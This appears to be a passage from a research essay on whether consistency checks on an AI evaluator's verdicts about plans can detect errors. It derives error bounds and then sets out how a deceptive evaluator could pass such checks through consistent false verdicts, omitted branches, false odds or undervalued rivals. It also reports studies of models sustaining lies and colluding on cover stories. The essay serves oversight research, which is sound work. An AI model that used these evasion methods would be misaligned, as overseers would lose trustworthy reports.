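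The corrected forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, which supports that caution. Correcting a model's forecasts with one rule made them more consistent under that rule, but not reliably under the others, and the gain was smallest for the chance node. The o1-mini violation rates are also two years old, and stronger models may do better.

### Evidence on plans

A direct test would apply the parent-child check to a language model's verdicts on plans or partial solutions. No published test of this kind has been found, although one may exist. Potash's problems about faulty machines have the right form for this check, but their branches are possible causes of a fault, not steps in a plan.

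*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads a partial solution to a maths problem and estimates the chance that the model writing it will finish correctly. The researchers let that model complete the solution several times and compare the estimate with the share of correct answers. This directly measures the error in the evaluator's estimates, but not whether its verdicts agree with one another.

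*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* already has suitable data, because its agents state their confidence in eventual success at every step. Each run follows only one branch, so the overseer can't compute a gap at any single node but could run a regression over many runs. Missing or unreadable answers are recorded as 0.5, and the overseer would have to remove them because each one looks like a sudden change in confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* has less useful data, because its method computes the parent's confidence from its children's. The two agree by construction unless someone also asks for a separate verdict on the whole task.

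Indirect evidence suggests that agents' verdicts drift in a predictable direction. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence rises sharply near the end of a task in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Confidence ought to rise in runs heading for success and fall in the others, so that the average stays level. If it rises in both, the earlier verdicts were too low compared with the later ones. The Martingale Score would miss this kind of shared rise.

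However, aligning runs by their last step can create a surge by itself, because an agent is more likely to stop when it has become confident. Comparing the average first verdict with the average last verdict over all runs avoids this problem. If the verdicts form a martingale, the two averages are equal whatever rule the agent uses to stop.

Language models break the same rules in forecasting, so their verdicts on plans would probably often fail a parent-child check. These results don't give a failure rate for plans, or show how closely the gaps in a plan tree would track the evaluator's real errors, because the correlations were measured across whole forecasters and differ greatly between rules.

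A direct test on maths problems would need only 4,200 verdicts, one on each of 200 partial solutions and one on each of 20 next steps sampled from every partial solution. The gap for a partial solution is the difference between its verdict and the average verdict on its next steps. If the verdicts on the next steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated verdicts on the same item have a standard deviation of 0.05, each gap has a standard error of about 0.07 and the average gap has one of about 0.005. Letting the model finish every solution would also give an estimate of the true chance of success from each partial solution, so the tester could compare each gap with the error in that partial solution's verdict. The hospital can move its records only once, but a simulated environment such as AppWorld would allow the same experiment on plans because they can be run repeatedly.

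## How much error a passed check rules out

An experiment on maths problems would measure how one model's gaps relate to its errors. Part of that relation holds for every evaluator and can be proved without an experiment. Fujimoto and colleagues derive it in a few lines of algebra.

### The error identity

Write g(s) for the consistency gap at a situation s and e(s) for the value error, so that the evaluator's verdict is U(s) = V(s) + e(s). Putting this into the definition of the gap gives

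g(s) = V(s) + e(s) − E[r + γV(s′) + γe(s′)]

True values satisfy the Bellman equation, so V(s) cancels against E[r + γV(s′)]. Only the errors remain:

e(s) = g(s) + γE[e(s′)]

A node's value error is its own gap plus the discounted average error of its children. The children's errors obey the same equation, so we can replace each of them by a gap and the errors one level further down. Repeating this for n levels gives

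e(s₀) = E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹g(sₙ₋₁)] + γⁿE[e(sₙ)]

Here s₀ is the root, sₙ is the frontier node the plan reaches, and E averages over the paths the plan might take. The overseer can compute the first part, the sum of the gaps, but not the second, the error at the frontier. If every gap is zero, only the second part is left. For chances of success, where γ is 1, the error at the root then equals the average error at the frontier.

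The derivation assumes a fixed way of acting. If the team always takes the option with the highest verdict at choice nodes, the identity still holds, provided that V means the true value of acting that way. That value may be lower than what the team could achieve with better choices. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) adds up gaps in the same way for a program that follows its own highest verdicts.

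### A tree with two levels

Suppose the hospital extends its tree by one level. After a clean trial copy, the record conversion runs without errors three times in four. After a corrupted copy, the first repair attempt works half the time. Only we know the true values in the table.

| Situation | Chance of reaching it | Verdict | True value | Value error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
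| Clean copy | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Corrupted copy | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Clean copy, conversion without errors | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | +0.08 | frontier |
| Clean copy, conversion with errors | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.70 | +0.16 | frontier |
| Corrupted copy, repair works | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | frontier |
| Corrupted copy, repair fails | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | frontier |

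Each gap and each frontier error counts in proportion to the chance of reaching its node:

gaps: 1 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × (−0.10) = 0.03

frontier errors: 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.10

The plan's verdict is 0.93 and the true chance is 0.80, so the value error of the whole plan is 0.13. The overseer sees only 0.03 of this error, the difference between the verdict and the 0.90 that results from averaging the frontier verdicts up to the root. It could correct the verdict to 0.90, which would still be 0.10 too high.

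The largest gap in the tree is at the corrupted copy, the only one of the three upper situations that the evaluator judged correctly. The gap comes from the frontier below it, where the evaluator overrates a failed repair. Every gap would vanish if the evaluator changed its verdicts to the ones it passed with in the first example, 0.70 on the corrupted copy and 0.90 on the plan. But its correct verdict on the corrupted copy would then be wrong, and its verdict on the plan would still be 0.10 too high.

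In practice, noise keeps the gaps from being exactly zero, so the overseer has to allow some tolerance. If every gap in a five-level tree lies within 0.02 of zero and the frontier is wrong by at most 0.05 on average, the root's error can't exceed 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15. With 20 levels the limit is 0.45. Comparing the root directly with the frontier verdicts limits the whole sum of gaps, and the overseer can make that limit small by collecting enough verdicts, but no number of verdicts from the same evaluator limits the frontier's average error.

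Discounting reduces the frontier error that reaches the root, but it is appropriate only if later results matter less. It multiplies the error by γⁿ, so with γ at 0.9 and 20 levels, only 12% of the frontier error reaches the root. The hospital cares as much about a record lost in the last step as about one lost in the first, so γ is 1 for its plan. Using a smaller γ would answer a different question, and the answer to the original one would be no more reliable.

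### When the evaluator supplies the branch probabilities

The identity uses the true branch probabilities. An overseer who gets them from the evaluator computes an apparent gap, and the error then has a third part. With pᵢ for the true probability of child i, qᵢ for the one the evaluator gives, no intermediate rewards and γ at 1,

e(s) = apparent gap + Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)U(sᵢ) + Σpᵢe(sᵢ)

As with noise, the middle term for two children is the error in the branch probability times the difference between their verdicts. Suppose the evaluator estimates that 80% of trial copies come out clean, but only 60% do. It correctly rates the clean branch 0.95 and the corrupted one 0.70, and it gives the plan 0.90. The apparent gap is zero because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, but the plan's true chance is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. The plan's verdict is 0.05 too high, which is the 0.20 error in the branch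 probability times the 0.25 difference between the children's verdicts. If the corrupted branch were correctly rated 0.20 instead, the same mistake would make the plan's verdict 0.15 too high.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) works out how far such mistakes can build up over many steps. The simulation lemma is a standard limit on the error in a plan's value when that value is computed from a slightly wrong model of the world. Its usual proof adds up the error from each step. If the evaluator misplaces 5% of the probability at every step, the total reaches 100% after 20 steps, and the limit no longer rules out any error.

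Lobel and Parr point out that this counts the same probability as misplaced several times. They track the probability on which the true and supplied figures agree. Each step preserves at least 95% of it, so at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, remains after 20 steps. For a plan that either succeeds or fails at the end, wrong branch probabilities can therefore shift the value by at most 0.64. If the evaluator misplaces 1% per step, the limit is 0.18.

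They prove that their version of the lemma for discounted rewards gives the tightest possible limit on the error. With γ at 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1% of the probability misplaced at each step, the older limit is 99 and theirs is about 50. No value can exceed 100, so even the better limit allows a large error, which is a good reason to take branch probabilities from past records where they exist.

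### What the size of a gap tells the overseer

If the tree continued to the end of every branch, the frontier error would disappear, because the outcomes there are facts. It would also disappear in a problem that never ends, since γⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The value error then consists entirely of gaps. For the endless case, Fujimoto and colleagues write it as

e(s) = A(s) / (1 − γ)

where A(s) is a weighted average of the gaps at s and at everything that can follow it, with weights that fall by a factor of γ for each step ahead. This is why zero gaps everywhere mean zero error everywhere.

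Nonzero gaps are much less informative. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average size of the gaps is C, the average size of the errors lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). With an average gap of 1 and γ at 0.99, a common setting, the average error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The upper extreme occurs when every verdict is 100 too high, because the discounted error of the next situation is then 99, which leaves a gap of 1. The lower extreme occurs when two situations follow each other in a loop and the evaluator rates one about 0.5 too high and the other about 0.5 too low. The gap is again 1 because errors of opposite sign add up.

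The signs of the errors can therefore matter more than their size. Suppose two evaluators are both wrong by 1 in every situation, but one is always too high and the other is too high or too low at random. With γ at 0.99, the first has a gap of 0.01 everywhere and the second has an average gap of 1. With γ at 1, the first has no gap at all. An overseer who picks the evaluator with the smaller gaps gets the one with the systematic bias. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that one evaluator can even have smaller gaps than another on average in every situation and larger errors in every situation.

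They also compared error with gap in value functions for five simulated robots. They trained each function on a single complete run of 1,000 steps, so no step was missing. The average error was 0.72 to 77 times the average gap, and the highest ratios came from the functions trained to make the gap small.

The size of the gap is more useful for comparing evaluators that make similar kinds of mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 60 functions with the same gap-minimising method on different data. In situations that arise when the robot follows the policy under evaluation, the functions' average gap and average error had correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 on the five robots. In situations from a noisier policy, the correlations were between −0.46 and −0.83, so the functions with smaller gaps tended to be less accurate.

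Zitovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that the gap can be useful for choosing the best of many policies from recorded data, without trying any of them out. They say earlier studies got discouraging results because they estimated and used the gap incorrectly. Their own method estimates the average squared gap more accurately, and they report favourable results on Atari games. In the 2023 version, they name Fujimoto and colleagues' work among the sources of the belief that the gap is useless for such choices. The two positions are partly compatible. A better estimate of the gap can improve a ranking of policies, but it can't turn the gap into a limit on the error, since the identity already assumes that the gap is known exactly.

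### Why a cut-off tree leaves the answer open

The guarantee that zero gaps mean zero error fails when even one relevant step is missing. Fujimoto and colleagues' smallest example has two situations. The first, s₀, always leads to the second, s₁, and there is never any reward, so both are worth 0. The data contains only the step from s₀ to s₁. With γ at 0.99, an evaluator can rate s₁ at 100 and s₀ at 99. The gap is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, but the verdict on s₀ is 99 too high. The gap is also zero for any other rating of s₁, as long as s₀ is rated at 0.99 times that number. A gap can also be large when the verdict on s₀ is correct. If the evaluator rates s₀ at 0 and s₁ at −100, the only gap in the data is 99.

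Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data lacks a situation that could follow from one it contains, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero gaps throughout the data. They explain in their slides on the paper that N recorded steps give N equations, but the situations at the two ends of those steps can supply up to 2N unknown values.

The same count works for a plan tree, where each parent supplies one equation and each node has one unknown value. A five-level tree with two children per parent has 31 parents and 32 frontier nodes, which gives 31 equations for 63 unknowns. Anyone can construct a set of verdicts that passes by assigning arbitrary probabilities to the 32 frontier nodes and averaging them up to the root. A deeper tree leaves more verdicts free. Ten levels give 1,023 equations for 2,047 unknowns, which leaves 1,024 free.

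A tree that stops before the plan ends is in this position because it leaves out what can follow each frontier node. The only exceptions are branches that end in a known success or failure. Adding levels can still help by moving the frontier closer to the end of the plan, where situations may be easier for the evaluator to judge. But any gain comes from better frontier verdicts, since the equations alone are no more restrictive than before.

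### An evaluator that rates everything 0.7

The simplest wrong evaluator that passes the check gives the same verdict every time, say 0.7, even for a plan that is certain to fail. At the hospital's first chance node, the weighted average of the children's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7. At a choice node, the highest of the children's verdicts is also 0.7, and at a forced step the two verdicts are equal. Every gap is therefore exactly zero, whatever the depth of the tree or the number of repeats.

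An evaluator that gives 0.7 at every step passes the check because the hospital's plan has no intermediate rewards and no discounting. With γ at 0.99, each gap would be 0.7 − 0.693 = 0.007. If a step earned a known reward of 0.1, the gap there would be about −0.1. Known rewards connect the verdicts to something outside the evaluator, and a plan whose only reward comes at the end has no such connection until then. The evaluator would also fail the product rule for steps that must all succeed, as the forecaster that always answers 50% does.

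An overseer would soon notice an evaluator that always gives the same verdict, but less obvious errors also pass the check. For example, an evaluator's verdict might always lie halfway between the true chance and 0.7. If the hospital's true chances are 0.90 for the plan, 0.95 after a clean copy and 0.70 after a corrupted one, this evaluator answers 0.80, 0.825 and 0.70. These verdicts are consistent, since 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.80. They rise and fall with the true chances and rank plans in the right order, but the evaluator gives 0.35 to a plan with no chance of success.

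An evaluator can also pass the check while estimating the probability of the wrong event. Suppose it treats "no records lost" as "no lost records reported by Monday". The probability of that event also obeys the averaging rule at every chance node, so the check will find no gap. But if staff rarely notice a missing record within two days, the evaluator will be far too optimistic about whether records were lost.

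Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, describe a similar danger for programs that learn both a model of their environment and a value function. If training pushes the two to agree, the program may end up predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. Discounting does not prevent this here, because the program predicts the rewards as well as the values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also train the program on real experience, and remark that self-consistency is "*not* all you need".

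### Which errors the check catches

The identity separates errors by how they are spread over the tree. The table applies when the overseer knows the branch probabilities and γ is 1.

| How the error is spread | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The parent is wrong and its children are right | The plan gets 0.90, but its children correctly average 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The error fades slowly with depth | The root is 0.40 too high, and the error falls by 0.02 per level | 0.02 at each parent, 0.40 between the root and level 20 |
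| The children's errors cancel | The clean branch gets 0.99 instead of 0.95, the corrupted one 0.54 instead of 0.70 | 0 |
| Parent and children share the error down to the frontier | Every verdict is 0.30 too high because the backup is incomplete | 0 |

The top row includes a chess tactic that a program misses from one position but detects from the next, such as the rook move that Fluri and colleagues found. The check can therefore expose errors that no human could detect, as long as the evaluator judges better from elsewhere in the tree. Situations unlike the training data may be good places to look for them, since Filos and colleagues found more disagreement between depths there.

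Errors that cancel don't affect the verdict on the plan, which is correct in the table's example. They matter if the trial copy comes out corrupted, because the team will then use the verdict of 0.54 to decide whether to carry on.

The error in the bottom row of the tree passes straight up to the root. KataGo's rating of the ring as safe was an error of this kind until the last moves before the capture. Whether the check catches such an error depends on the depth of the tree as well as the evaluator. If the evaluator detects only after 12 steps that the backup is incomplete, a tree with 15 levels shows a gap but one with ten levels doesn't. An overseer can't know in advance how deep to go, and if the evaluator never detects the problem, no depth is enough.

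No one has measured how common shared errors are in verdicts on plans. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies a related kind of error, in which a language model gives the same wrong answer each time someone repeats the question. As models get larger, errors that vary between repeats become much rarer, while the repeated ones stay about as frequent or increase. All four types of error detection in the study had serious trouble catching the repeated errors. This result may not carry over to plan trees, because comparing a parent with its children is different from repeating a question. If it does, a stronger evaluator would produce fewer gaps, and the check would miss a larger share of its remaining errors. In the study, repeated errors often differed from one model to another, and evidence from a second model's internal states made them easier to detect.

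## How a deceptive evaluator passes

KataGo overrated its rings by mistake, but an evaluator can also make this kind of error on purpose. A *consistent liar* is an evaluator whose verdicts are false but satisfy every linking rule. Building one takes only the arithmetic the overseer uses to run the check.

### The construction

The liar works from the bottom of the plan tree to the top:

1. It picks false verdicts for some of the frontier nodes.
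2. It applies the linking rule to each parent in turn, up to the root.
3. It reports the results when the overseer asks.

Suppose the hospital is considering a contractor who would convert its records. There is a 0.7 chance that the contractor's software reads the old format properly, and the move then succeeds with probability 0.9. There is a 0.3 chance that the software misreads some fields, and the move then succeeds with probability 0.1. The plan is truly worth

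0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

The liar favours this plan, so it calls the second outcome 0.8 and works out what the plan's verdict has to be:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87

The overseer averages the verdicts on the two outcomes, weighted by probability, and gets 0.87. This matches the plan's verdict, so the gap is zero. But one frontier verdict is 0.70 too high, and that outcome has a probability of 0.3. By the error identity, the plan's verdict is therefore 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 too high.

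Asking a deceptive evaluator again doesn't help, because it repeats its answers. Extending the tree helps only if the evaluator has no false verdicts for the new nodes. Suppose that after a misreading, the contractor has an even chance of finding the fault early, and the move is truly worth 0.18 if that happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. The evaluator can report 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.8 and so agree with its false verdict on the misreading. It can't keep doing this past the end of the plan, but by then the hospital may have lost its records.

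### True values for a different goal

A deceptive evaluator's numbers can be correct answers to a different question. Suppose that out of every 100 moves in which the software misreads fields, 10 lose nothing, 20 lose records in an obvious way and 70 lose records without anyone noticing for a year. When the software reads the format properly, every loss is obvious. The chance that *nobody notices a loss within a year* is then 0.9 if the software reads the format properly, 0.8 if it misreads fields and 0.87 for the whole plan. An evaluator trying to make the move look successful would give exactly these verdicts.

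Any set of verdicts is correct for some goal. Adding the consistency gap to each step's real expected reward gives new rewards for which the verdicts satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, because the gap is the amount by which they missed it under the real rewards. If every gap is zero, the new rewards equal the real ones throughout the tree, and the liar's goal differs from the hospital's only in what counts as success below the frontier.

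No comparison of the same verdicts can catch the deceptive evaluator. Suppose a second hospital has a contractor who really does succeed 80% of the time after misreading some fields. An honest evaluator there would answer 0.87, 0.9 and 0.8, the same numbers the deceptive evaluator gave. Any test that rejected the deceptive evaluator on those numbers would reject the honest one too. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a fact about the frontier from some other source.

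Following the liar's verdicts at each step can also make things worse than the initial choice of plan alone would. At a choice node, the liar rates highest whichever option best serves its own goal. If the team could pay for an audit of the converted records, the audit would lower the chance that a loss goes unnoticed, so the liar would rate skipping the audit above paying for it.

### Omitted branches, false odds and undervalued alternatives

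An overseer may have good evidence about the outcomes of the favoured plan, which makes it risky to lie about them. A deceptive evaluator can then give true verdicts on those outcomes and deceive in other ways.

If the evaluator draws the tree, it can leave out the harmful branch. When it lists only the outcome in which the software reads the format properly, the plan and its single child both get 0.9. Requiring an "anything else" branch helps the overseer little, because the evaluator can give that branch a probability of 0.02 and an honest, low verdict of 0.1, and the plan still gets 0.88.

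A branch with a harmless description can also include a harmful outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People approve its plans based on what it predicts the vault's camera will show. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine. A tree that branches on camera pictures would put "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone and the picture is misleading" in the same branch. The branの probabilities would still add up to 1, and no branch would appear to be missing.

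A deceptive evaluator can also pass by understating the probability of the bad outcome. If it gives the misreading a chance of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the plan is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Its verdicts on both outcomes are true, but records of the contractor's past conversions would expose the false probability.

A deceptive evaluator can even tell the truth about everything in the plan it favours and lie about the rival plans. Suppose the hospital could instead convert the records itself, with a true chance of success of 0.80. The evaluator rates that plan at 0.50, with frontier verdicts lowered to match, and rates the contractor's plan at its true value of 0.66. The maximum is 0.66, so the choice node passes, and the hospital's chance of success is 0.14 lower than it could have been. This lie is hard to discover even afterwards, because nobody carries out the plans whose results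 would contradict it. If many hospitals follow the same advice, about 66% of their moves succeed, as the evaluator forecast.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

Ordinary training could produce false verdicts of this kind, even without a motive to deceive. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, one part of the AI, the predictor, works out what will happen and what the camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they know the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly about situations they can't follow.

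Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the planned actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If people sometimes label an example wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. After training, it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

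Whether the human simulator passes a parent-child check depends on where the branch probabilities come from. If they match what people believe, the simulator passes, because someone who reasons correctly from one set of beliefs obeys the averaging rule. If they come from a better-informed source, it can fail, as one of Christiano and colleagues' examples shows. A robber tries to take the diamond, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robbery. One of the vault's planned actions looks harmless, such as reading the same memory location over and over, but has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera. People think this chance is 1%. The diamond will therefore look safe about 50% of the time, but people would expect it to look safe 2% of the time.

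A person who sees the safe-looking diamond would think a successful defence and a corrupted camera equally likely, so the simulator gives the diamond a 0.5 chance of being safe. If the diamond is visibly gone, it gives a chance of about 0. The predictor gives each outcome a 50% chance, so these verdicts average 0.25. Before the video, the same person would have given the diamond a 0.01 chance, so the gap is −0.24. Christiano and colleagues point to a different sign of trouble in the same example. Over many runs, the simulator reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but almost never both, although the two events should be independent.

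A slightly different reporter avoids the gap. It uses all the predictor's information to forecast what people will believe in the end, rather than reporting what they would believe now. At every node, it gives the probability that people will finally think the vault's diamond is safe, and these probabilities obey the averaging rule with the true branch probabilities. The hospital's figures of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.87 are forecasts of this kind.

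### Is the truth the easiest story to keep consistent?

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests might expose lies, which depends on honest answers being easier to keep consistent than dishonest ones. This is plausible for people. Someone with an invented alibi has to remember it, extend it to questions nobody expected, and never let the truth out by accident. An overseer can make each of these tasks harder for an evaluator by asking for verdicts in separate calls, adding branches it could not have foreseen, and asking many questions.

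Separate calls can expose a deceptive evaluator that invents its numbers on the spot, since it may say 0.8 in one call and 0.6 in the next. An honest evaluator's answers agree across calls without any coordination because it applies the same method to the same facts each time. But a deceptive evaluator's answers agree for the same reason if, in each call, it works out afresh the chance that nobody will notice a loss.

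A counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* has the same feature. The centre, which also published the report on the vault, considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same reassuring answer whether or not the diamond is there. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a "random seed" to pick a possible world that fits the camera pictures, then describing that world. The same internal state leads to the same choice, so the reporter could tell the same false story in separate calls.

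Asking about unforeseen branches is also more likely to catch an improviser than a liar with a fixed goal. If the overseer asks what happens when the contractor's software drops blank fields, an improviser has to invent a verdict that fits numbers it gave in calls it can't see. A liar that values plans by whether anyone will notice a loss can apply the same standard to blank fields, though it has the extra work of estimating what the staff would notice as well as what would happen.

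Christiano and colleagues ask whether this extra work could make honesty the easiest policy for a model to learn. If training compares the reporter's answers across randomly chosen situations, each dishonest answer might have to match any of an enormous number of others. They reply that the reporter could play a "look consistent game". It starts from what people would believe, searches for patterns that people would find suspicious, such as the two events that almost never occur together, and shifts its answers until the patterns disappear. Shifting them in the right direction requires finding where human beliefs are wrong, which could mean running the huge predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, this could take far less computation than translating the predictor's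 knowledge honestly.

They also give a general argument that some way of cheating should exist, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. However, they call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honesty a large advantage in computation. Nobody appears to have settled how much computation cheating would take compared with honesty.

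Slips are the best hope of the three, because they require only an imperfect liar. If it accidentally gives the true value in 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one slip in 200 answers is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The overseer may still miss the slip, because averaging shrinks slips along with noise. Suppose one of nine answers about the misread fields is 0.1 instead of 0.8. The average falls to 0.72, and the gap at the plan is only 0.02, about what noise would produce if each verdict had a standard deviation of 0.05. An overseer who suspects lying should therefore also look at the nine answers one by one. This is less likely to catch a liar that goes directly to its false valuation, because it has fewer chances to give the true value by mistake.

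### Computing from a false premise

Experiments with implanted facts show that a language model can work out new answers from a false premise. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, separately trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that assumed the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. False facts also affected its estimates of quantities several logical steps away, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

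The model kept believing most of these facts when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, but its belief fell only slightly. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the trained model often argued back with supporting details. A liar can therefore answer unforeseen questions consistently without remembering its earlier answers.

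The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge, which were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. An overseer could have exposed the contradiction with two separate calls. A false valuation probably has to be plausible to survive many kinds of question, and "the staff will repair the misread fields in time" is much more plausible than an inverse cube law of gravity.

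A model with an implanted false fact is also closer to being honestly mistaken than to lying, since a liar keeps track of the truth too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that it is hard to tell whether such a model holds the belief or is playing a role, and that its belief may change with the context. False beliefs that come from the prompt are weaker, and Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a training method that strengthens prompted beliefs, but models still abandoned them when challenged over several turns. A liar that depends on an instruction in its prompt may therefore be easier to catch than one whose training shaped its valuation.

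### Looking for the truth inside the model

A related dispute concerns a language model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed using activations to find what a model knows, without relying on its answers or on human labels. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a model are likely to share.

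Contrast-consistent search takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A small program called a probe turns the model's activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and a further penalty stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) replied that other features satisfy the same constraints. One such feature is what the hospital's staff would believe. If they would give "no records were lost" a probability of 0.95, they should give its negation 0.05, whatever happened to the records. Even an irrelevant feature can pass. A probe that answers yes to every question mentioning a server, and no to all others, gives one answer in each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the two add up to 1.

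So consistency alone doesn't determine which feature the probe finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No". It then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which isn't guaranteed. The linking rules of a plan tree are more demanding than a rule about negation, but they have the same weakness, because both the true values and the staff's eventual beliefs satisfy them.

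### How long models keep up a false account

Studies of sustained deception usually put their follow-up questions in the same conversation, where the model can read its earlier lie. This makes lying easier than it would be in a check that uses separate calls.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put seven open-weight models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each model received a public recommendation to hold a stock and an illegal inside tip about a coming merger. It then decided whether to trade, reported its reasons to a manager, and answered a direct question about whether it had known of the merger. No prompt told the model to use or hide the tip. Each model completed 100 runs for every combination of four system prompts and five kinds of pressure, both alone and in teams of three.

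Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and kept up a false account through the follow-up question in 31.0%. For teams, whose members could exchange messages before the decision, the figures were 68.2% and 62.2%. Only runs with an illegal trade could count as sustained deception, so about 88% of the single agents that traded and 91% of the teams that traded were still lying at the end. Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories within the teams. Training on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading, roughly halved the teams' rate of sustained deception, from 62% to 30%.

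These rates show that asking directly often doesn't get a truthful answer. They are weaker evidence about a plan tree, because denying knowledge of a merger once is much easier than giving dozens of consistent numbers.

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the researchers told models to deceive consistently. They used 200 questions each on trivia, translation and arithmetic. After giving a false answer, the model did an unrelated task and then got a follow-up that rephrased the question or built on the false answer. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if the same model answered the question correctly without the instruction to deceive.

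| Model | First answers that were deceptive | Follow-up answers that were deceptive | Share of those that matched the first lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71% | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B | 80% to 99% | 7% to 8% | 47% to 59% |

GPT-4o was also fairly consistent when it lied twice, with up to 88% of its second lies matching the first. For o1, multiplying the last two columns shows that about 69% of follow-ups continued the same lie. If each further question were an independent test with the same odds, o1 would continue the lie through five of them only about 16% of the time, which supports asking many questions. But o1 dates from 2024, and these models had to invent a wrong answer to each question, which is the kind of lying that consistency checks catch best.

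*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains the test most like a parent-child check. The researchers gave 16 models a shuffled list of facts about who can contact whom, forming a chain of 3 to 80 people with one link missing. The model had to say whether the first person could reach the last, and the correct answer was no. In a follow-up question, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch of the chain that contained the same missing link. The main score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, adjusted for any preference for the word "yes" or "no".

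Such contradictions became more common as the chains grew. They appeared in chains of 20 people for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and in chains of five for the weaker phi-4. Wu and colleagues treat a contradiction as evidence of deception when the model also consistently favours one kind of answer. They concede that contradictions alone could come from guessing on hard questions. But an honest model that systematically loses track of long chains could show both signs, so the evidence doesn't establish deception. The score also can't detect a consistent liar. A model that gives the same false answer to both questions scores near zero, as a truthful one does, and Wu and colleagues would classify it as hallucinating rather than deceiving.

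## Checking the ends of the tree against known answers

Linking rules can't expose an evaluator whose false verdicts are consistent with each other, but a few facts from outside the evaluator often can. An *anchor* is a node whose correct verdict the overseer knows independently of the evaluator. In the example of the contractor whose software may misread some fields, the deceptive evaluator gave the move a 0.8 chance of success after a misreading. If the hospital rehearses that situation 50 times on a test server and only five rehearsals succeed, the node becomes an anchor with a correct verdict of about 0.1. The linking rule then gives the whole plan 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 instead of 0.87.

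This works because of the error identity. If every gap is zero and every frontier verdict is right, the root's verdict is right too, even if nobody could have judged the plan directly.

A consistency check can therefore use answers known to be correct to establish that another is correct, but only where the known answers determine the unknown one. At a chance node with known branch probabilities, only one verdict on the parent is consistent with the verdicts on its children. A sceptic can object that such cases are rare. Knowing that each of the contractor's references is genuine doesn't settle whether the contractor is reliable, and the hospital could have asked many other questions. A consistency check on such answers rules out some combinations, but the answers could still be all honest, all false or any mixture of the two.

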